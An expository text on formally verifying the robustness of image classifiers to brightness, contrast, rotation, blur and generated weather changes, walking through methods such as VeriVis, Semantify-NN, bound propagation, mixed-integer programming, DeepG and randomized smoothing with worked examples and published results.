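Brightness and contrast changes each have a single parameter, which makes robustness to them easier to prove. Stored pictures have discrete pixel values, so robustness can be proved by testing every setting that produces a different image. When pixel values are continuous, a verifier has to check whole ranges of settings at once.

### Trying every distinct picture

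Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so different settings of a transformation can produce the same picture, and the network then gives the same answer. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei and colleagues use this in a program called VeriVis. It works out which settings produce distinct pictures and runs the network on each distinct picture, so it either finds every violation in the range or proves that there are none.

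For brightness, the only shifts that matter are the whole numbers from −255 to 255, which makes 511 settings at most.

For contrast, VeriVis multiplies every pixel by a factor c. If the results are rounded down, then as c rises, a pixel of value n reaches the value m at c = m/n, and no pixel changes between two neighbouring fractions of this form. There are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 such fractions, whatever the size of the picture. For example, if a picture contains only the grey levels 100 and 200, then as c rises from 1 to 1.05, the lighter pixels change at 1.005, 1.01, 1.015 and so on, and the darker ones at every second of these values. The infinitely many factors in that range therefore produce only 11 different pictures.

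Pei and colleagues checked 15 systems in this way: six ImageNet classifiers, four driving networks, and image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They shifted brightness by up to 100 grey levels either way and scaled contrast by factors from 0.5 to 2. A classifier violated the specification if its top prediction changed, and a driving network if its steering output moved by more than 0.1. For each system, they averaged the number of violating settings per picture over ten pictures, and the table shows the lowest and highest averages in each group.

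| Systems | Brightness, out of 200 settings | Contrast, out of up to 32,512 settings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | 22 to 43 | 3,219 to 8,596 |
| Driving networks | 36 to 90 | 5,769 to 18,452 |
| Commercial services | 25 to 101 | not tested, because of cost and delay |

Unlike the failure counts from random or gradient-based searches, these numbers do not depend on how well a program searched. But the ranges are wide. Doubling the pixel values, for example, turns everything above half brightness white, so some of the violations are probably at settings that a person would not call benign. The averages also don't show how many of the ten pictures had no violations.

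Pei and colleagues examined one picture in detail and found no obvious pattern in the brightness shifts at which the classifier failed. They also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based search. This ratio exaggerates the weakness of the search, because a single violation is enough to refute a specification. A better measure would be the number of pictures for which violations existed but the search found none.

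The paper's summary reports that VeriVis verified an average of 31.7 per cent of the test images. This average covers four changes (median smoothing, two operations that thicken dark or light areas, and mirroring) on a single classifier, MobileNet, and excludes brightness and contrast.

For the classifier VGG-19 on a laptop, checking all the brightness shifts of one picture took about 5 seconds, and checking all the contrast factors took about 225 seconds. The method needs no access to the network's internal numbers, so it also works on commercial services. Its running time depends on the number of pictures and the time per answer, so it can handle networks far too large for other verifiers. One could also apply it to a vision-language model that runs without random sampling. This would take 200 queries per picture and question for the brightness range above.

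VeriVis would need to check 6.5 million versions of each image to cover brightness and contrast together, with rounding after each step. This would take more than ten hours per image at VGG-19's speed.

Mohapatra and colleagues object that nobody can enumerate every value of a continuous parameter. Their objection applies when the network receives unrounded values, for example because the software brightens the picture after converting it to decimals. A proof then needs a method that handles ranges of values.

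### Making the transformation part of the network

Most verifiers take a network and an allowed range for each of its inputs. For a picture, these ranges describe a pixel-wise ball. To check a brightness change, one can add a first layer that takes only the brightness change b and outputs the brightened picture. The verifier then checks a slightly longer network with a single input.

A network for pictures of two pixels shows how this works. It has two classes, and its margin for the picture (0.6, 0.2) comes from three ReLU units:

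- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.3)
- margin = 0.15 + h₁ − 2h₂ − 5h₃

On the original picture, h₁ is 0.3 and the other two units are zero, so the margin is 0.45.

The added layer turns b into the pixels 0.6 + b and 0.2 + b. Putting these into the formulas gives:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.3 + 2b)
- h₂ = ReLU(2b)
- h₃ = ReLU(−0.1) = 0

The third unit depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁. Since b raises both pixels equally, it cancels, and the difference stays at −0.4. The verifier can therefore set h₃ to zero for every shift, provided it combines the formulas of the two layers. If it recorded only the range of each pixel, it would have to allow the difference to vary.

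A contrast layer works the same way. Scaling the contrast by c around the mean of 0.4 changes the pixels to 0.4 + 0.2c and 0.4 − 0.2c. Their sum stays at 0.8 and their difference is 0.4c, so h₁ and h₂ are constant and h₃ becomes ReLU(0.3 − 0.4c). The answer stays the same as long as c is above 0.525.

The brightness layer can be reused more widely than the contrast layer. Brightness adds two numbers, x + b, and a verifier can handle this sum even if x is also unknown. Elboher and colleagues, who used such layers for the Airbus classifier, point out that the same brightness layer therefore works for every picture and can also allow a little independent noise at each pixel. This allowance is useful because cameras round their measurements, and one grey level, or about 0.004, covers the rounding in both the original and the brightened picture.

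Changing the contrast multiplies a pixel's distance from the reference value m by c. If both the distance and c were unknown, their product would be a problem, because verifiers typically accept only weighted sums of unknowns. The pixel values must therefore be fixed, which means building a separate network for each picture and leaving out the noise. Brightness and contrast can still vary together, because c(x − m) + m + b is a weighted sum of b and c once the picture is fixed.

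Exposure also fits this scheme because multiplying the pixels by 2^e is the contrast formula with a reference value of 0. A change of up to half a stop either way corresponds to a factor between 0.71 and 1.41. Gamma is harder because the pixel value follows a curve as γ changes, so the verifier needs straight lines that bound the curve from above and below.

### Adding the clipping

Real pictures also clip at 0 and 1. Mohapatra and colleagues build the clipping into the added layers with two ReLUs:

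clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

| z | ReLU(z) | ReLU(z − 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

This is exact, and any verifier that can handle ReLUs can handle it.

The two-pixel network shows how a proof that ignores clipping can fail for real pictures. For a shift of −0.4, the brightness formula alone gives (0.2, −0.2), where the margin is 0.15. Clipping changes the picture to (0.2, 0), which shrinks the difference between the pixels. This makes h₃ 0.1 and the margin −0.35. The network's answer holds for every negative b without clipping, but with clipping it changes once b falls below −0.33.

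Clipping also makes verification harder. If z lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the clipped value lies between 0.9 and 1. But a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately gets 0.9 to 1.1 for ReLU(z) and 0 to 0.1 for ReLU(z − 1), so its range for the difference is 0.8 to 1.1, which includes values above the maximum pixel value of 1.

### Bounding the margin over a whole range

Suppose we want to prove that the two-pixel network gives the same answer for every b between −0.1 and 0.1, where no clipping occurs. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value and uses them to compute the bounds for the next layer.

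Here h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₃ is 0. The margin is lowest when h₁ is as small as possible and h₂ as large as possible:

0.15 + 0.1 − 2 · 0.2 = −0.15

The verifier cannot rule out a negative margin, although the true minimum is 0.25. As in the contrast example in the first section, the calculation combines values that never occur together, because h₁ is 0.1 only when b = −0.1 and h₂ is 0.2 only when b = 0.1. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe this loss of dependencies as the main source of error in plain interval arithmetic.

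Branch and bound deals with the error by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. Splitting the range at b = 0 is enough here:

| Range of b | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.15 |
| −0.1 to 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 |

Both halves have a positive bound, so the answer holds for every shift in the range. The bound of 0.05 is still well below the true minimum, but any positive bound is enough for the proof.

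Another way to reduce the error is to pass on formulas instead of ranges, which is what Wang and colleagues do. For all b in the range, the sum inside h₁ is positive, so h₁ is exactly 0.3 + 2b. The sum inside h₂ changes sign, and its ReLU has a bend. If z denotes the sum inside a ReLU and lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, a straight line limits the ReLU from above:

ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

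For h₂, this gives h₂ ≤ b + 0.1. The margin is therefore at least

0.15 + (0.3 + 2b) − 2(b + 0.1) = 0.25.

The b cancels, and one calculation proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, the line above each bend introduces some error, and later layers enlarge it. Wang and colleagues therefore combine such formulas with splitting.

They can split on a unit as well as on an input. Splitting on a unit separates the case where its sum is positive from the case where it is not, and the bend disappears in each case. In the example, the two kinds of split coincide because the sum inside h₂ changes sign at b = 0.

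Splitting the inputs soon becomes infeasible for a pixel-wise ball, because halving the range of each of 1,024 pixels just once creates 2¹⁰²⁴ parts. Halving the range of the brightness change b creates only two. For brightness and contrast, Wang and colleagues therefore halve the ranges of all the pixels together. This covers the line of brightened pictures with small boxes and ignores the rest of the ball.

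More parts are needed when the range comes close to a failure. The example network changes its answer just above b = 0.225. With interval arithmetic, a part that starts at a given b can cover slightly less than half of the remaining distance to 0.225. Six parts are enough to prove the range from 0 to 0.22, but no finite number of parts reaches 0.225.

Researchers continue to compare verifiers every year, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

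### The same network on a pixel-wise ball

If each pixel may change independently by up to 0.1, the two-pixel network is not robust. Darkening the first pixel and lightening the second gives (0.5, 0.3). The sum is still 0.8, so h₁ and h₂ keep their original values, but the difference is now −0.2. This makes h₃ equal to 0.1 and the margin

0.15 + 0.3 − 5 · 0.1 = −0.05.

A verifier for the pixel-wise ball would report this violation, although the network keeps its answer under every brightness shift of the same size.

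The violation is still meaningful, because the picture (0.5, 0.3) is the original with its contrast halved. With two pixels, changes in brightness and contrast can together produce every nearby picture, so every violation in the ball corresponds to some combination of the two. With 1,024 pixels, they cover only a two-dimensional slice of the ball, so a violation may not correspond to any such combination.

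Verification can be easier with fewer inputs, even if the network has more layers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares verifying the controller directly on pixels with a framework called SEVIN, which has about 1/600 as many inputs. SEVIN's network has many more layers than the controller alone, but it scales better, which the paper attributes to having fewer inputs.

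### Semantify-NN and the splitting of the range

Mohapatra and colleagues call their added layers Semantify-NN. They placed the layers in front of classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, and ran existing verifiers on the combined networks.

The clearest published figures related to brightness are for lightness, which describes a colour together with hue and saturation and runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding to the lightness of a grey pixel is exactly a brightness change with clipping, but for a coloured pixel it also changes the differences between the red, green and blue values.

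For each picture, the verifier looked for the largest change of lightness up to which it could prove that the answer holds. A grid search then looked for the smallest change that causes an error. The true limit lies between the two. The table shows averages over 200 pictures:

| Network | Proved from pixel ranges | Proved with added layers | Proved with added layers and splitting | Smallest error found |
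|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers of 2,048 units | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Traffic signs, four layers of 256 units | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The first column of results comes from calculating how much each pixel's value can change under a given change of lightness, then letting all pixels vary independently within those limits. This method is valid, but on the first network it proves robustness only to a change of 0.001, or about a quarter of a grey level. The added layers and splitting together prove robustness to a change of 0.244, which is 7 per cent below the smallest change found to cause an error.

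Mohapatra and colleagues tested each picture against only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the proved limits could be lower if the proofs had to rule out every wrong class. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 60 to 70 per cent accurate. The paper gives its results for combined brightness and contrast changes only as a graph, with contrast changes of at most 1, 3 and 5 per cent.

The splitting matters because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, a verifier of this kind that handles a set of pictures in one pass also proves the property for all blends of those pictures. For plain brightness changes, the blends add no new pictures to the proof. For example, a half-and-half blend of x + 0.02 and x + 0.08 is x + 0.05, which is already in the range.

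Clipping pixel values at 1 can bend the path a picture follows as the brightness shift b increases. For example, a shift of b = 0.1 turns the two-pixel picture (0.95, 0.2) into (1, 0.3). An equal blend of these two pictures is (0.975, 0.25), but the real picture at b = 0.05 is (1, 0.25). A verifier that covers the whole range in one pass must prove the property for the blend too, although no brightness shift produces it. Splitting the range into shorter parts keeps the blends closer to the real pictures.

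Plain splitting runs the verifier separately on each part, so the time grows in proportion to the number of parts. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few parts were enough for colour changes. They also propose a form that needs less computation, which calculates the range of each unit on every part, merges these ranges, and continues with a single set of bounds. They developed it mainly for rotation, where plain splitting would need tens of thousands of parts.

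### Finding the exact shift at which the answer changes

A proof over a single parameter can sometimes avoid approximate bounds. As b increases, the scores of a ReLU network change linearly, with bends only where the sum inside some unit crosses zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method, ExactLine, that finds all these bends.

The method goes through the network layer by layer. In the first layer, every sum is a straight-line function of b, so division gives the point where it crosses zero. These points divide the range of b into pieces. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer are again straight-line functions of b, so the method can repeat the same step.

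In the example, h₁ bends at b = −0.15 and h₂ at b = 0. From b = −0.2 to b = 0.4, where no pixel needs clipping, four values describe the margin completely:

| b | −0.2 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

On the last piece, the margin falls by 2 for each unit of b, so it reaches zero at b = 0.225. This gives the exact limit in one calculation. A verifier that can only check whether the property holds over a fixed range has to approach the limit step by step, for example by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

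Restricting the problem to a line also limits the work. With d ReLU units in each of k layers, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to d^k. This is large for deep networks, but far smaller than 2^(dk), the number of combinations of units being on or off. In practice most units do not change sign along the line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units.

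They did not use it to prove robustness to brightness, but in one application they followed the straight line from a black picture to each CIFAR-10 test picture to measure how much each pixel contributes to the answer. The points on that line are dimmed copies of the picture, so the same calculation would also show the level of dimming at which the answer changes.

ExactLine was also applied to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, where it revealed a stretch of "strong left" advice within a region of "weak left". A plot of sampled points had missed this stretch.

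When brightness and contrast vary together, the settings fill a rectangle instead of a line. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm for such two-dimensional cases.

### Writing the network as a system of inequalities

A more general exact method turns the specification into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Industrial solvers for such programs already existed for tasks like scheduling. To verify a network, one uses a solver to search for a solution that violates the property. Showing that no such solution exists proves the property.

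Weighted sums are already linear, but each ReLU needs a translation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, as follows:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)
- a is either 0 or 1

The unknown a indicates whether the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third lines force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

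For the two-pixel network with b between −0.1 and 0.1, only h₂ needs such an unknown. The sum inside h₁ is always positive and the one inside h₃ is always negative, so their formulas are plain equations. A violation would require

0.45 + 2b − 2h₂ ≤ 0.

With a = 0, h₂ is 0 and a violation would require b to be −0.225 or less. With a = 1, h₂ is 2b and a violation would require b to be at least 0.225. The allowed range for b contains no such values, so no violation exists. If the upper limit were 0.25 instead, the solver would return a violating shift, such as b = 0.23.

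Solvers for mixed-integer programs also use branch and bound. They first let a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. For a ReLU, this has the same effect as the straight line above the bend. If the easier problem has a solution that may be a violation, the solver splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1.

Every 0/1 unknown can double the number of cases, so it helps to show in advance that as many units as possible stay on or stay off. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough ranges quickly, then refine them only for units that could still go either way. They also calculate the ranges only for the allowed changes. When they used ranges for all possible pictures instead, the average time per picture in one test rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. That test used a pixel-wise ball, but restricting the ranges should also help with brightness, because most units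 stay fixed along a short line of pictures.

### The first exact checks of contrast and brightness

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, apply this method to image transformations. For a fixed image, they multiply each pixel by a contrast factor μ, add a brightness value ν, and pass the result to the inequalities for the network. They prove that the complete program has no solution exactly when the network is robust. Their formulas do not clip the pixel values, so the guarantee applies to the unclipped transformation.

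They stress completeness as an advantage over an earlier unpublished framework, apparently VeriVis, which they describe as a heuristic search. That description seems wrong for stored pictures, where VeriVis tries every distinct result of a transformation.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio compare two altered copies of a handwritten digit to explain why a pixel-wise ball is unsuitable. The brightened copy is a distance of 17.16 from the original, and the copy with random noise is 16.02 away. Any ball around the original that contains the brightened copy therefore also contains the noisy copy, although it is much less clear that a network should still recognise it.

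These distances are probably Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), although the paper describes them as the largest change in any pixel. The brightness values in the experiments suggest that pixels range from 0 to 1, in which case no pixel could change by more than 1. As a Euclidean distance, 17.16 would correspond to a uniform shift of about 0.61 for a digit with 784 pixels. The argument works for either measure.

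Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked the robustness of a small convolutional network, with 1,481 units and 93 per cent accuracy, on 100 digits it had classified correctly. They gave the solver 200 seconds for each picture. It reached an answer for all 100 pictures on four of the five ranges of contrast and brightness, and for 97 on the widest. These answers took between 1 and 10 seconds on average. The network was robust on only 2 pictures for the four narrower ranges and on none for the widest.

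These results would show extreme brittleness if the mildest range covers brightness shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 and contrast factors of 0.99 to 1.01, as it appears to. But the paper's definition names contrast before brightness. If the ranges follow that order, the transformation multiplies every pixel by at most 0.03 and then adds about 1, which leaves an almost uniformly white picture that no network could be expected to recognize. The experiment shows that an exact method can determine within seconds whether a small network is robust to such transformations, but its robustness figures are weak evidence of brittleness. The solver returns the settings that cause each violation, so displaying a few of the resulting pictures would show which order is right.

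## How are rotation, blur and other harder transformations handled?

A rotation has a single parameter, the angle, just as a brightness change does, but it is harder to handle in a proof because a pixel's value doesn't change linearly with the angle. Blur is hard because the strength of a typical blur enters its formula through an exponential, and weather is hard because real weather has no exact formula.

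### One pixel under rotation

To rotate a stored picture, a program works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point of the original would land there. That point usually falls between the original pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four around it. In the standard method, bilinear interpolation, each of the four has this weight, with distances measured in pixels:

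(1 − horizontal distance to the point) · (1 − vertical distance to the point)

Take a black picture with a single white pixel, ten columns to the right of the centre and one row above it. Turning the picture clockwise moves the white spot down over the pixel directly below. At an angle θ, that lower pixel gets its value from the point 10 cos θ columns to the right of the centre and 10 sin θ rows above it. Its value is therefore

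(1 − |10 − 10 cos θ|) · (1 − |1 − 10 sin θ|)

until θ reaches about 11.5 degrees, after which it is 0 for the rest of the range considered here.

| Angle | 0° | 2° | 4° | 5.74° | 6° | 8° | 10° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0 |

The curve bends slightly as it rises and turns sharply at 5.74 degrees, where the point moves into the space between a different set of four pixels. In a real picture, every pixel has its own curve, and the curve for a pixel far from the centre has many such sharp turns.

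### Enclosing the curve between lines

The simplest way to represent this pixel in a verifier is by its range, which is 0 to 0.95 for angles from 0 to 12 degrees. The range omits how the pixel's value depends on the angle, so the verifier must let every pixel vary independently over a wide range.

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines, one below and one above. Both lines are formulas in the angle, so a verifier can take account of how pixels change together. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, build on this method. For the upper line, the procedure is as follows:

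1. Choose many angles at random and calculate the pixel's value at each.
2. Find the line that lies on or above all these values with the smallest average gap.
3. Calculate how far the curve could rise above the line between the chosen angles, and raise the line by that amount.

The last step makes the method sound. It requires a proved limit on how fast the curve can change, as a grid of brightness tests does. Here the limit applies only to a pixel's value, not a whole network, so it follows directly from the interpolation formula.

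The example pixel changes by at most 0.19 per degree. If the line has a slope of 0.15 per degree, the gap between line and curve changes by at most 0.34 per degree. With a chosen angle every 0.1 degrees, no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a chosen one, so raising the line by 0.017 is enough. The actual programs reduce this correction with branch and bound, which divides the range further only where the largest violation might still lie.

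Two lines work better over a narrow range. Between 0 and 3 degrees, the example curve is almost straight, and two parallel lines only 0.003 apart enclose it. Between 0 and 12 degrees, a single upper line hardly helps. It must be at least 0.90 high at 6 degrees, the middle of the range, so whatever its slope, the area under it is at least 0.90 times the width of the range.

Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines on each side. For the example pixel, two upper lines are enough to follow the peak:

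- value ≤ 0.1 + 0.15θ
- value ≤ 1.82 − 0.15θ

| Enclosure for 0 to 12 degrees | Enclosed area |
|---|---|
| Range of values only | 11.4 |
| One line below, one above | at least 10.8 |
| One line below, two above | 6.1 |

One could also split the range at the peak and verify each half separately, but this takes two runs of the verifier, while using several lines covers the whole range in one. The lines can't follow every curve because the area they enclose must be convex, so extra lines help less when a curve goes up and down several times.

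### Proved rates for rotation

Batten and colleagues compare their results with DeepG's published ones on two tests. The first rotates handwritten digits through a range of 30 degrees, which they divide into ten pieces of 3 degrees. The second combines a rotation of 2 degrees with a shear (a sideways slant) of 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs, which they divide into four pieces. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

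| Test | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | DeepG | Single lines, stronger verifier | Several lines, stronger verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 99.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shear | 68.5% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the verifier. Batten and colleagues use one based on mixed-integer programs, while DeepG's results come from a faster, less exact verifier. The extra lines add only 1 point because each piece is small enough for single lines to fit well.

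The extra lines matter more when the range isn't split. On a small convolutional network for digits, they raised the share of pictures proved robust from 20 to 48 per cent for a 10-degree rotation, and from 0 to 10 per cent for changes of scale up to a factor of 1.3. The verifier could not prove or disprove robustness for most of the other pictures within the limit of 30 minutes each.

Batten and colleagues also count the pictures for which the verifier found a violation, but these counts are unreliable evidence of brittleness. For a small two-layer network, the verifier using single lines proved 20 per cent of pictures robust to a shear and found violations for 80 per cent. With several lines, the figures were 26 and 74 per cent. If both runs used the same 50 pictures, the second run proved at least three pictures robust for which the first had reported violations. Those violations must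 be images that lie between the lines but that no shear produces. To confirm a real failure, one has to transform the original picture using the reported parameter and run the network on the result.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies this approach to the distortions that arise when a camera's angle to a flat surface changes.

### Many small pieces

Short ranges are easier to enclose, so verifiers often split rotations into many pieces, as they do with brightness changes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 100 digits, combining rotation by up to 2 degrees with contrast changes of up to 10 per cent and brightness changes of up to 1 per cent. The numbers of pieces in the table come from *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues,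 2026), which used the same test.

| Pieces per picture | Digits proved robust | Time, each piece separately | Time with shared proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 3.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 216 | 91% | 9.3 s | 3.8 s |
| 512 | 93% | 20.6 s | 7.5 s |
| 1,000 | 95% | 38.5 s | 13.4 s |

Dividing each of the three ranges into four, six, eight or ten parts gives these numbers of pieces.

Wide ranges remain difficult to verify even when they are split into small pieces. When Fischer and colleagues split rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 pieces, the verifier proved 82.1 per cent of the pieces but only 15 per cent of the digits, since a digit is proved only if all its pieces are. The unproved pieces must have been concentrated on certain digits, because practically no digit would have passed all 200 if each piece had failed independently with a probability of 17.9 per cent.

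### Sharing proofs between pieces

Neighbouring pieces lead to similar calculations, and Fischer and colleagues use this to save time. Their verifier first builds a template, which is a set of ranges for the units at some layer within which the rest of the network provably gives the right answer. Suppose the template's ranges are 0 to 0.5 for one unit and 0.2 to 0.9 for another. If the bounds for a new piece are 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.8, they fit inside the template, so the proof for that piece is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If the bounds don't fit, it continues as usual, so using templates never makes a result less certain.

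To build a template for rotations, the program rotates the picture to an angle in the middle of the range and finds the largest pixel-wise ball around the rotated picture that the verifier can prove. This ball is only an intermediate step and needn't contain the other rotated pictures, because different input images can lead to overlapping ranges deeper in the network.

If the L layers all take equally long and a share ρ of the pieces fits a template at layer k, sharing avoids this fraction of the work:

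ρ · (L − k) / L

If a network has seven layers, the template is at the second layer and 90 per cent of pieces fit, templates save at most 64 per cent of the work, a speed-up of 2.8. Making and checking the templates takes time, which reduces the gain. Fischer and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.6 to 2.9 in the test with three combined changes. For the 40-degree rotations, the best speed-up was 1.4, with three templates.

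Das and colleagues found that sharing can also slow verification, by up to 14 per cent, when few pieces fit a template. They attribute this to ReLUs whose inputs change sign within a piece, each of which makes the bounds less exact. A template must allow for every such ReLU in all the pieces it covers. If these ReLUs differ from piece to piece, there are too many for the verifier to prove anything about the template.

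Their program, FastCert, tries the templates on 200 sample cases and uses them only where it predicts a gain. This reduced the average slowdown in unfavourable cases from 10.1 to 1.6 per cent. Overall, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of sharing. These timings are all for arbitrary changes to a few pixels. For rotation combined with contrast and brightness, Das and colleagues report only how often pieces fit, and the patterns were similar across networks and layers.

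### Blur as a weighted average

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The list of weights, called the kernel, is the same at every position, and applying it across the picture is a convolution. A proof is easy if the weights are straight-line functions of the strength t, as in this kernel for a row of pixels:

(t/3, 1 − 2t/3, t/3)

At t = 0 it leaves the row alone, and at t = 1 it averages each pixel equally with its two neighbours. The row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes

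0, t/3, 1 − 2t/3, t/3, 0.

For a fixed picture, each pixel of the blurred version is a weighted sum whose only unknown is t. An added layer can therefore calculate the blur exactly, as it does for contrast. The result needs no clipping, because an average of pixel values between 0 and 1 stays in that range.

Gaussian blur, the type most common in image software, does not have this form. Its kernel has a weight at distance k of

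e^(−k²/(2α)) / √(2πα)

where α is the square of the blur radius. The central weight is 0.399 for α = 1 and 0.282 for α = 2. A half-and-half blend of the two kernels has a central weight of 0.341, but the real kernel for α = 1.5 has 0.326. A proof for blends of two Gaussian kernels therefore doesn't exactly cover the Gaussian blurs in between. One can divide the range of α into short steps and allow a small independent error at each pixel to make up the difference.

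The same approach works for other blurs whose kernels are blends of fixed kernels, such as a simple model of camera shake. But blending a sharp picture with a heavily blurred one keeps the sharp edges and adds a halo, so it is a poor model of a slightly out-of-focus lens.

### Changes defined by an image generator

For fog or snow, one can train a second network to produce the altered pictures. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generator that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered version G(x, z). It learns from pairs of original and altered pictures. Different values of z produce, for example, different amounts of fog. The specification is:

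for every z of size at most δ, the classifier gives G(x, z) the correct label.

The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network with z as its input. Image generators usually end in S-shaped functions that keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and these have no straight pieces for a verifier to work with. Wu and colleagues first enclose each S-curve between straight lines. If the verifier then finds a violation that the real network doesn't have, they add lines that exclude it and try again.

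They applied this to 100 correctly classified pictures for each kind of change, with a time limit of 20 minutes per picture. The table shows how many they proved robust in some of the tests.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
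| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The rows can't be compared directly, because δ has no physical unit. The same δ may mean a faint change for one generator and a strong one for another, and its effect can vary between pictures. The networks are also much smaller than standard ones such as ResNet.

The same work shows how much a proof can add to a test. Two digit classifiers, trained by different methods, were 78.7 and 79.5 per cent accurate on sheared digits from the generator. At δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues proved robustness for only 37.0 per cent of the digits with one classifier and 73.8 per cent with the other. This gap was not visible from the accuracy figures, though part of it may arise because one network is easier to verify.

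Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. If the generator never learned to produce thick fog, the guarantee does not cover thick fog. In the extreme case, a generator that ignores z returns the same picture for every setting, and the classifier passes easily. In theory, under favourable training conditions, a real altered picture is likely to lie close to one that the generator can produce, but the proof covers only the generated picture. Wu and colleagues therefore want people to inspect the generated pictures and any violations, because a violation may show a real weakness of the classifier or an unrealistic picture from the generator.

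A trained network can also replace a known formula that verifiers can't process. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, uses one to model blur. Because the formula is known, engineers can measure the difference between the network's output and the exact result.

### Voting over random transformations

The proofs described so far don't apply to networks of the size common for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing does, because it uses only the network's outputs and doesn't require calculating what happens inside. Li and colleagues use it in TSS (transformation-specific smoothing). Their program, called the smoothed classifier, applies random settings of a transformation to copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most frequent output.

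Suppose the random brightness shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If someone brightens the picture by b before it reaches the program, the network still receives shifted copies of the original, but the shifts now centre on b. When b is small compared with σ, the two distributions largely overlap, so the vote can't change much.

Let p₁ be the probability of the leading answer on the original picture and p₂ that of the runner-up. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After a shift of size b, the leader's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − b/σ), and that of any other answer is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + b/σ). The leader therefore stays ahead for all shifts smaller than

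radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.1 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.256:

| Brightness shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer, at least | 90% | 78% | 61% | 50% |
| Any other answer, at most | 10% | 22% | 39% | 50% |

This argument requires that two transformations in a row have the same effect as a single one. Brightness shifts meet this condition only if pixel values aren't clipped. With clipping at 1, brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues' guarantee is for unclipped values.

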